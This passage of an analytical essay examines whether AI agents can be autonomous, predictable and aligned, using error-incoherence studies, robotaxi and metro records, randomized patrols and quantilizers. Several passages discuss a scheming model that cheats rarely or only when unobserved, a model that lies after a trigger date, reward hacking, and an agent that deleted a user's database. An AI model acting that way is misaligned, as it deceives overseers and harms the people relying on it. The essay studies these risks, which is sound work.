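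Whether the reply is reassuring depends on how errors add up. Suppose an agent makes a million independent invoice payments, each equally likely to be $11 too high or $9 too low. The variance is 100 and the squared bias is 1, so error-incoherence is 0.99. The random errors largely cancel, leaving a typical discrepancy of about $10,000, but the bias of $1 per payment adds up to $1 million. In a job where one large mistake is fatal, the variance would matter more.

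### Inability, intent and occasional misconduct

RobertM also objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. The smallest imitation optimisers missed the target because they could not follow the path, and nobody would call that misalignment. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but found the distinction between ability and propensity confusing, since a lack of ability can cause a propensity. The distinction still matters to a company, because more training in the relevant skill may fix a lack of ability but would only make an agent with a wrong aim more effective.

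Misalignment can also show up as variance. Suppose an agent should never cheat but does so in a fraction *m* of its runs. If cheating counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the error is *m* and the variance, as before, is *m*(1 − *m*). Error-incoherence is therefore

*m*(1 − *m*) / *m* = 1 − *m*

An agent that cheats in 96% of its runs scores 0.04, and one that cheats in 1% scores 0.99. But the second agent might have the same dishonest aim on every run and act on it only when a good opportunity arises. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true of a schemer that acts on every run, but one that waits for rare opportunities would show up mostly as variance, and one that behaves perfectly during tests wouldn't show up at all.

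*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three failures that contribute to the variance. An agent may lose track of an instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the variance, and suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. It doesn't report any results.

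Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the agent's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about one of the best-documented forms of misalignment. The gap was large for the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. If training objectives are poor, they expect this gap to cause most errors as capable models make fewer errors of other kinds, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

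### What "incoherence" means

In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has confused thoughts or works against itself. The study used "incoherence" only for the share of error that comes from variance. RobertM accused the paper and its publicity of switching between the two meanings. A co-author accepted that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

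Hägele and colleagues then revised both *The Hot Mess of AI* and their blog post. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", though the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, still has the earlier term. In the blog post, they now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They also describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But the paper's revised abstract still suggests that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

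The paper gives a theoretical reason for expecting this. Language models are dynamical systems, and only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM's post replies that the fraction that write grammatical English is also tiny, yet language models do it because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every interesting property takes work to train in, but said the open question was what the remaining errors would look like, which the theoretical argument can't settle.

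RobertM thought that results from tiny models were almost no evidence about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in small systems often continue in much larger ones, and that he trusted them more than thought experiments. This is a reasonable defence of measuring trends, but here the direction of the trend differs between model families. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings, but those were the opinion survey and the imitation optimisers. Results were mixed in the third setting, the language models people actually use.

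### The same answers under other measures

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the study's results on size. They ran the study's own code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with one correct option and two wrong ones.

| Nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 correct, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 correct, 8 the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
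| 4 correct, 3 and 2 for the wrong options | 0.997 |
| 3 for each option | 0.940 |

The models in the top two rows vary their answers equally often, but the one that is usually right gets the highest possible score for incoherence, because this version of the formula counts all of a model's error as variance when its most common answer is correct. The version based on Brier scores, which Hägele and colleagues also used, gives the same two models about 0.89 and 0.11, so the choice of formula isn't the main cause of the gap.

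In these multiple-choice tests, a model's score over a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from its usual answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model answers one question correctly in 8 of 10 attempts and gives the same wrong answer to another all 10 times. It differs from its usual answer twice and is wrong 12 times, so it scores 0.17. A stronger model that answers one question correctly every time and the other in 9 of 10 attempts differs once and is wrong once. It scores 1, although it differs from its usual answer half as often as the weak model.

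Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Larger models were therefore more consistent overall, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. A customer can judge how much a model's answers will vary from its overall consistency, but not from variance's share of its error.

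This objection applies less to the finding about longer reasoning. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so rising accuracy can't have increased the scores there.

### Tests on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They used a different test from the original study, asking each model 175 short questions 20 times each. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity or indifference was unlikely to explain a contradiction.

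On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The average was about 2.4 for a model trained to write insecure code, which earlier work had found to be broadly misaligned. When asked 20 times who it was, this model gave five incompatible identities. Researchers often use such models to study misalignment and usually report how often the models give misaligned answers, but that rate doesn't show whether a model has a stable bad aim or keeps changing its story. The ordinary models' low scores are weaker evidence, because the questions were easy to answer consistently and none of them involved long work with tools.

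Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated random from persistent inconsistency in the probability estimates of seven newer models. For example, a model might estimate a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's claim is true if it is careful, and a 50% chance if it is not. The model should then give the claim an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and repeated some sets of questions in three wordings. A difference between the model's estimate for the claim and the calculated figure is noise if it changes with the wording and a persistent inconsistency if it remains.

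GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log odds. GLM's gap was mostly noise, which averaging several answers should reduce, but Gemini's had a clear persistent component that asking again wouldn't remove. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The amount of reasoning did not predict the size of the gap, either between models or when one model reasoned longer about a reworded question. Hägele and colleagues found a different pattern, though Potash measured how well a model's answers agreed with each other, not how much of its error was systematic or random.

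### When nobody knows the right answer

Potash's check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it is useful for questions that nobody can mark. Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If it overestimates every source's honesty and calculates correctly, its answers will agree with one another and the check won't detect the error.

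Hägele and colleagues faced the same limit when they removed the answer options from the safety questionnaires. They could no longer calculate the bias because they had no target to measure it from, but they could still convert each reply into a list of numbers and measure how widely the replies scattered.

For most real work, the target is what the principal wants, which may be unclear or may change. If the repair agent always postpones security updates to keep the payment page online, repeated runs can show how reliably it does so, but not whether that is an error. To determine that, the company has to decide whether it would rather have the updates or the uptime.

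## Agents that are autonomous and predictable

An agent can work without supervision and still be predictable. Unsupervised agents usually meet situations that nobody listed in advance, but people can often forecast what an agent will do in them, because it can correct for events its designers never considered. Its owner can also make it more predictable by keeping it where such events are rare.

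### Situations that nobody listed

The first premise nearly follows from what people mean by "agent". If the company could list every situation the repair agent would face overnight and the right response to each, it could write an ordinary program instead.

New situations arise whether or not an agent is supervised. For example, a bank might change its card system at 2 a.m. A supervised agent would pass the problem to a programmer, while an unsupervised one would handle it alone. The lack of supervision makes the result less predictable only if the agent is harder to predict than the programmer, and a tired programmer isn't especially easy to predict.

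People can forecast the result of a situation without having listed it in advance. For example, nobody has listed the exact traffic a car will meet tomorrow, but it will probably resemble today's in the ways that matter for safety.

### How a thermostat deals with surprises

A room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. An open window raises that loss by half. A thermostat switches a 4-kilowatt heater on when the room falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C. The table compares the room's average temperature, once it has settled, under the thermostat and under a timer that runs the same heater half the time, whatever the temperature.

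| Disturbance | Thermostat: time heater is on | Thermostat: room | Timer: time heater is on | Timer: room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C outside | 25% | 20°C | 50% | 30°C |
| 0°C outside | 50% | 20°C | 50% | 20°C |
| 0°C outside, window open | 75% | 20°C | 50% | 13°C |
| 0°C outside, six visitors giving off 0.6 kW | 35% | 20°C | 50% | 26°C |
| 10°C outside, sunshine adding 1 kW | 0% | 20°C | 50% | 40°C |
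| −15°C outside, window open | 100% | 12°C | 50% | −2°C |

With the timer, an observer who knows nothing about the weather or the visitors can predict how long the heater will run but not how warm the room will be. With the thermostat, at least in the first five rows, the same observer can predict the temperature but not the running time, which varies to keep the temperature constant. The thermostat's designer never had to list visitors or open windows, because the device responds to the temperature regardless of what changed it. The second premise is therefore right about the thermostat's actions, for this observer, but wrong about the outcome.

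W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, gave the general rule in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety says that an agent can hold a result steady only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that need different responses. If each disturbance would lead to a different outcome under any one response, then

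number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

An agent that can respond in only four ways to twelve such disturbances will produce at least three different outcomes. The timer has only one response, so its six disturbances produce six different temperatures.

Anyone who wants predictable outcomes in a changing world therefore has to accept varied actions, as Deep Blue's programmers did. If the company made its repair agent follow a fixed list of edits, it could predict every edit, but the state of the payment page would depend on what had gone wrong that night. The law sets only a minimum variety of responses, and an agent with plenty of them may still choose the wrong one.

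*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) lists a trade-off in which more adaptable AI systems are less predictable. This is plausible for a system's actions but often wrong for the outcomes. One of the paper's own case studies even suggests the opposite for outcomes. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, followed fixed rules and did not adapt. It pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and could do so repeatedly. Pilots had not been properly trained on MCAS, and two aircraft crashed.

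MCAS also shows how feedback fails. An agent can only regulate what it measures, so a thermostat next to a hot oven leaves the rest of the house cold. The repair agent edits code until the tests pass, so it is fairly predictable that they will pass. Whether customers can pay depends on how well the tests measure whether payment works.

### The operating envelope

In the last row of the table, the heater runs constantly and the room still falls to 12°C. The thermostat works only within a certain range of conditions, which is its operating envelope. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "validity envelope" and defines it as the largest set of cases that meets two conditions:

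average success ≥ *ω*

average forecasting loss ≤ *σ*

The owner chooses both limits. The system doesn't have to work everywhere, because the owner can refuse cases outside the envelope. The table describes an invented robotaxi and assumes that a forecaster knows its success rate for each type of trip.

| Conditions | Share of trips | Success rate | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in good weather | 70% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
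| Freeway without roadworks | 10% | 99% | 0.010 |
| City streets in heavy rain | 15% | 95% | 0.048 |
| Roadworks | 5% | 60% | 0.240 |

Suppose the owner requires 99% success and a loss of no more than 0.01, and must accept or refuse each row as a whole. The envelope then includes everything except roadworks, with average success of 99.03% and a loss of about 0.009. It includes heavy rain, even though one in twenty of those trips fails, because the many good trips in fine weather raise the average. If each row had to meet both limits separately, as a passenger in heavy rain would presumably prefer, the envelope would shrink from 95% of trips to 80%.

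### Driverless trains

A driverless train is predictable in large part because physical barriers limit what it encounters. It runs on its own track, usually in a tunnel or on a viaduct, and many stations have doors along the platform edge. The train can do little besides accelerate, brake and open its doors, but that is enough because the walls and fences keep out most disturbances.

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018 (*World Report on Metro Automation*, 2020). By 2023 such lines covered 1,686 km, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. Railway Technology reports that the Dubai Metro has had one train fault per four million kilometres. That figure measures reliability, not injuries, but it suggests that a passenger can predict an uneventful journey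 with some confidence.

The controlled conditions that make a driverless train predictable can still fail. In January 2022, a platform door on Shanghai's Line 15 trapped a passenger, and a driverless train struck and killed her. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes the accident to a malfunction or an operational error in the safety mechanisms. The doors keep people away from the train, so predictions about the train also depend on the doors working properly.

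### Robotaxis on city streets

Robotaxis are a harder test because they share the road with everyone else. A robotaxi may drive only under set conditions, which engineers and regulators call its operational design domain. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a passenger safety plan covering an expanded domain for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The approval let Waymo offer driverless rides in more of Northern and Southern California.

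Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo calculates these rates itself, but it uses crash reports that the federal regulator publishes, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed. Waymo's injury rate also varied less between cities than the human rate. It ranged from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences in how often people report crashes may explain part of that range.

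A crash rate can be low without being predictable, but two editions of the Waymo data allow a rough test of predictability. Through March 2026, Waymo had recorded 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles. At that rate, one would have predicted about 36 injury crashes in the next 50.7 million miles. The June figures imply about 26. The forecast was nearly 40% too high, but much closer than a forecast based on the human rate, which would have been roughly 190. It applies to the whole fleet and can't identify which trips will end in a crash.

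All of these figures describe driving under restricted conditions. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and Waymo's March edition notes that its cities had no significant snow. Quartz reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads.

### When the world leaves the envelope

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways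 amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In effect, the company and the regulator disagreed about whether the errors were mostly variance or mostly bias. The regulator has the better case. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions. When it resumed the service, the same kind of error came back. By November, an observer who knew this history could have predicted more incursions, though not their dates.

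A company can easily keep its cars off freeways because freeways are on the map. But a construction closure may appear overnight, and a car can stay out of it only by recognising it, which these cars had failed to do. A rule that excludes closures therefore does little to keep such cars out of them, though it is still useful in defining where the cars are meant to drive.

Weather causes the same problem. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. A recall over flooding two weeks earlier had evidently not solved the problem. Suspending service across a whole city is a crude limit, but it doesn't require each car to recognise a flood.

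Restrictions also have drawbacks. SFist pointed out that the freeway pause in May left holiday travellers without a freeway route to San Francisco's airport by Waymo. The invented robotaxi would lose a fifth of its trips under the stricter rule. Driverless lines made up only 9% of the world's metro length in 2023, partly because converting an old line is expensive. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for the best combinations of success and predictability instead of maximising either one. A taxi company might reasonably give up many trips to avoid one death, while a company drafting adverts with an agent could tolerate more failures.

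Changing an agent's behaviour is a less certain remedy than restricting where it works. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo was also driving more miles by then, so the cars may have improved, but the problem continued on ordinary streets inside their operating envelope.

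Waymo responded to the November freeway incidents in both ways. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, and it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Anyone can predict that no passenger rides will enter a freeway work zone while the pause lasts, but it is much harder to predict how well the new software will work. Potter reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it has restored supervision where it can't yet rely on its predictions.

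### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no natural boundary like a track or a city limit, because people can ask it for anything they can type. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that general-purpose models have no single task or specification to check them against. It proposes forecasting success case by case and rejecting the cases that look doubtful. For example, a data team might use a model to reformat each file only if a separate predictor expects a correct result.

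The company could do this with the repair agent, since forecasters can already rank coding tasks by difficulty before an agent starts. It could also wait until the agent has drafted a repair and have another program decide whether to release it. The second program's prediction is easier because it can use the draft, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. Both kinds of predictor learn from past cases and may make wrong predictions with high confidence when a request is unlike any of them, so the second premise still partly applies to such requests.

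Limits on permissions don't depend on recognising the request. If the repair agent has no access to the live database, the company can predict that it won't delete the database, whatever anyone asks and whatever the agent is trying to do. Replit separated its development and live databases after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data in 2025, and ExxonMobil gave its data engineering agent less freedom than its abilities allowed. These are individual companies' decisions rather than controlled comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the robotaxi record. Limits can also fail if they are set up wrongly, as when Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems after somebody misconfigured the tests that should have contained them.

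Fewer permissions can make the main result less predictable. By Ashby's law, an agent with fewer responses can correct for fewer disturbances. If the repair agent may edit only the payment page's own code, it will fix faults in that code and fail whenever the fault is elsewhere, so whether the page works in the morning depends more on what went wrong. Narrowing the task makes the result more predictable, because the agent then meets fewer disturbances. A company that restricts its agent to the payment code should also give it only faults it can fix there.

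## Agents that are unpredictable and aligned

Some ordinary jobs are counterexamples to premise 3 of the popular argument, which is that nobody can align an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict. In these jobs, the principal wants the agent to be unpredictable. For example, a burglar can easily avoid a night watchman who walks the same route at the same times, so the watchman's employer wants him to vary his rounds.

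### Two gates and one guard

Suppose a warehouse has two gates but only one guard. A thief gains 2 by finding the main gate unguarded, 1 by finding the side gate unguarded, and nothing by meeting the guard. The owner loses whatever the thief gains. The thief can watch the warehouse for months before choosing a gate.

If the guard always stands at the main gate, the thief uses the side gate and gains 1. Now suppose the guard draws lots every morning and stands at the main gate with probability *p*. The thief can expect to gain 2(1 − *p*) there and *p* at the side gate. The owner wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

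2(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 2/3

| Guard's plan | Thief's expected gain at the main gate | At the side gate | Gain from the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the main gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the side gate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Main gate with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Main gate with probability 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The fair coin is no better than never leaving the main gate, so randomness helps only if the probabilities are right. The choices also have to be truly random. A guard who repeats a cycle of two days at the main gate and one at the side gate is at the main gate two thirds of the time. But a thief who has worked out the cycle can gain 1, 1 and 2 on successive days, an average of 4/3, which is twice as much as with the random draw.

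The guard is doing exactly what the owner wants, but before the draw nobody knows where the guard will be that day. The owner knows that *p* is 2/3, yet even the best possible forecast has an average Brier loss of 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, which is close to the 0.25 for a coin toss.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a program called ARMOR that solves a larger version of this game. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to choose which roads should have vehicle checkpoints and which terminals dog teams should patrol.

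The underlying model is a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The police lead by committing to a set of probabilities, and the attacker then chooses a target. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that the police go first because criminals can see patrols and, over time, estimate the chance of meeting one. The police therefore plan as if the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the day's random draw.

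Experts estimate what each side would gain or lose from an attack on each target, with and without police there. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. If police guard the target with probability *c*, the attacker can expect

30(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 30 − 40*c*

This is negative when *c* is above 3/4. The police can then predict that a rational attacker will leave the target alone, even though the attacker can't predict where the police will be.

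Jain and colleagues point out that guarding each target in proportion to its value ignores how an intelligent attacker would respond. Proportional guarding happens to be right for the two gates, but not if the warehouse also has a back door worth 0.5. The best plan never guards it, because a thief can already expect 2/3 at the gates. Proportional guarding would send the guard to the back door one day in seven and raise the thief's expected gain at the main gate to about 0.86.

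Before ARMOR, the airport police rotated their checkpoints with some random changes. A study of the old schedules found that the police never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running, so an attacker who saw one on Monday knew which road would be clear on Tuesday. In simulations, simple pattern recognition could exploit such schedules, and ARMOR's method did better. Three dog teams placed by ARMOR's method also did better than six placed with equal probability at every terminal, with average scores for the police of 1.11 and −1.47 across four versions of the game.

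Evidence from the airport is weaker. By January 2009 police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that ARMOR scheduled. They detected 30 drug-related offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints and many other things varied. Drug arrests are also weak evidence of whether ARMOR deters terrorists. A controlled trial would have required attackers, travellers and the economy to stay much the same for months. Ordóñez and colleagues report that the Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have used related systems, which suggests that security agencies value the method but doesn't measure its benefit.

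*ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains that officers can adjust or override ARMOR's schedules, which limits its autonomy. In practice, officers chose not to. ARMOR is unpredictable to the police only until it produces a schedule, whereas an attacker remains uncertain afterwards.

### Sampling from ordinary actions

Randomness can also protect a principal who has given an agent a flawed goal. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for an agent called a "quantilizer". An agent that maximises its stock market profit might choose a plan that crashes the market, if nobody included crashes in its goal. A quantilizer instead starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the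 actions by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this safer. If a person would take action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm, which can't be negative, and adding up the results gives

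quantilizer's expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm ÷ *q*

Suppose a person's ordinary actions cause an average of $5 of harm. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's actions cause at most $50 on average. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may always choose an action that a person would take one time in a million.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible replies. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third, a "hack", appears 2% of the time and has true quality of 0.4, but a flawed measure gives it the highest score. The table shows what different quantilizers would do.

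| Rule | Chance of the hack | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.40 |

The maximiser is perfectly predictable and gives the worst replies. A principal would do better with either of the less predictable quantilizers. However, the one with *q* = 0.1 still chooses the hack one time in five, because sampling limits the damage from a bad goal without correcting the goal.

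The guarantee depends on how good the ordinary actions are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed measures in a small numerical model. When the measure overrated rare, poor outputs, selecting by score first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, but heavier selection then lowered it towards 0.10. When the largest error was on an already common output, selection lowered the true reward from the start.

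*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model to imitate what a good person would do, and warns that the model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. A smaller *q* also makes the quantilizer more capable by selecting rarer actions, which people have the least reason to trust. Not every starting distribution represents ordinary behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies, among other decision rules, a quantilizer that starts with all outcomes equally likely, a starting point that does not make seizing power unusual.

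The guarantee also weakens when the agent repeats the choice. If it picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it ordinarily would be. If it instead picks once from the top tenth of complete plans, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely.

Carey adds that the guarantee fails if an action's unmeasured benefits could be arbitrarily large. Ordinary actions might then look fine on average only because huge hidden benefits in some cancel huge hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer might select the harmful ones. In three simulated games, Carey found that agents trained to maximise a flawed score all exploited it, and that quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a game involving a hopping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

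### Moves and proofs that nobody expected

Sometimes people use an agent because they can't predict what it will produce. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, as its developers wanted. Like Deep Blue's programmers, they could predict that their program would try to win but not which moves it would make.

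A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, based on human play, would choose move 37 at most once in 1,000 times. It could choose the move every time only if *q* were 1/10,000, which would raise the limit on harm to 10,000 times the ordinary level. The method suppresses brilliant moves along with hacks because both are rare. In Go, a principal can safely do without that protection because a bad move can only lose the game.

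Outside games, a principal can often check a surprising answer even if they couldn't have predicted it. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Anyone can now check the answer, 89,681 × 96,079, with a calculator. Mathematicians can use a program such as Lean to check every step of a proof that an AI has found. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, and checking the proof doesn't show whether the agent did anything harmful while looking for it.

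*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts that original, unpredictable outputs are one reason to use AI, and recommends forecasting whether the output will be good instead of forecasting every step. For example, a company might want a marketing speech to be surprising, but also want to know in advance that it will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience.

### Being aligned and being known to be aligned

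The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that alignment is an impossible aim. A language model could learn a practically infinite number of rules and meet a practically infinite number of situations, but researchers can test it in only a few of those situations. For example, a model could learn to tell humans the truth, or it could learn to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that moment fits both rules, so Arvan concludes that researchers can't discover which one a model has learned until it is too late. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

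Arvan's argument is about what researchers can know, and it leaves open whether a model is aligned. A model that had learned the honest one of the two rules would be telling the truth even if nobody could prove it. The argument also doesn't depend much on unpredictability, because the second rule fixes the exact moment when the lying starts.

It also doesn't follow that both rules are equally likely. All of a chef's past meals are consistent with the theory that he will start poisoning his customers next Tuesday, but diners sensibly ignore that theory because they have no reason to believe it. Arvan's own solution relies on the same kind of judgement. He thinks only police, military and social practices can adequately align AI, as they do people, but the evidence that these practices work is also a finite record of past behaviour.

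Arvan's argument about strategy is better. A misaligned model that wanted power would have a reason to behave well only when observed. The dishonest rule is therefore more plausible than the poisoning chef, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't rule it out.

Researchers may find other evidence inside the model. Amodei hopes they will understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability methods have deep problems of their own and can't support very confident conclusions. If so, companies may have to decide whether to release powerful agents without being nearly certain that the agents are aligned. That uncertainty would be a good reason for caution, but not evidence that a particular agent is misaligned.

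However, unpredictable actions can make misalignment harder to detect. An honest guard should be at the main gate on about 600 of 900 days, and the owner should be suspicious of a count below about 570 or above 630. But a corrupt guard could leave the main gate on the right number of days and tell a thief which days to come, and each absence would look like the result of an honest draw. If the guard were always supposed to stay at the main gate, a single absence would reveal the fraud.

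To deal with this, the warehouse owner can use a computer that the guard can't influence to make the draw, and then check that the guard follows it. So premise 3 is false as a claim about which agents can be aligned, but a weaker version is true. If a principal can neither predict an agent's actions nor inspect how it chooses them, it is much harder to know whether the agent is aligned.

### Complete safety

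Yampolskiy claims that unpredictability rules out *completely* safe AI. His claim is narrower than Arvan's, since he thinks people can still make AI safer. Part of his case comes from Rice's theorem in computer science, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But people can prove things about particular programs. A program that can only print "main gate" or "side gate", chosen at random, will never print the combination to the safe. More generally, an agent that chooses at random among harmless actions is both unpredictable and safe.

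Yampolskiy would therefore have to show that nobody can restrict a superintelligence to harmless actions. This is plausible for an agent with internet access and broad permissions, because nobody can list everything it might do. But predictable machines also fail to meet the standard of complete safety. One of Shanghai's driverless trains killed a passenger, even though these trains follow fixed tracks and a timetable.

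### Predictability before performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance, because trust, control, legal liability and safety all depend on it. For example, a court may need to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the harm an agent caused.

In the warehouse example, an owner who always put predictability first would keep the guard at the main gate and lose 50% more on average than with the random draw. The owner could then predict both the guard's position and a loss of 1 whenever a thief comes. The random draw lowers the average loss to 2/3 but makes each theft harder to forecast, because a thief at the main gate gets either 2 or nothing.

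The owner can get the lower loss without giving up all predictability. If thieves made 900 attempts on the main gate, the average loss would probably be within about 0.06 of 2/3. But a predictable average is little help if losing the goods behind the main gate once would bankrupt the business. In that case, the guard should never leave that gate.

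## Why the three still tend to appear together

A principal decides how much autonomy to give an agent, usually after judging how well it will do the job. That decision links autonomy to unpredictability and misalignment, though not always in the direction people expect.

### When delegating pays

Suppose a manager must decide each day how many extra staff a shop needs. The right answer, *θ*, has an average of *μ* and a variance of *s*. The manager can't see *θ* in advance, so her best choice is *μ* every day, and her average squared error is *s*. An agent that can see *θ* chooses *θ* + *b* + *e*, where the bias *b* is the same every day and *e* is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of *v*. Its average squared error is *b*² + *v*, as in the earlier split between bias and variance. Delegating therefore pays when

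*b*² + *v* < *s*

In this model, autonomy depends on who decides. The bias *b* measures misalignment, as long as it comes from the agent's aim and not from a lack of skill. The variance *v* measures how unpredictable the agent's error is to someone who knows its average. The table compares three agents when *s* = 4.

| Agent | *b* | *v* | *b*² + *v* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 2 | Delegate |
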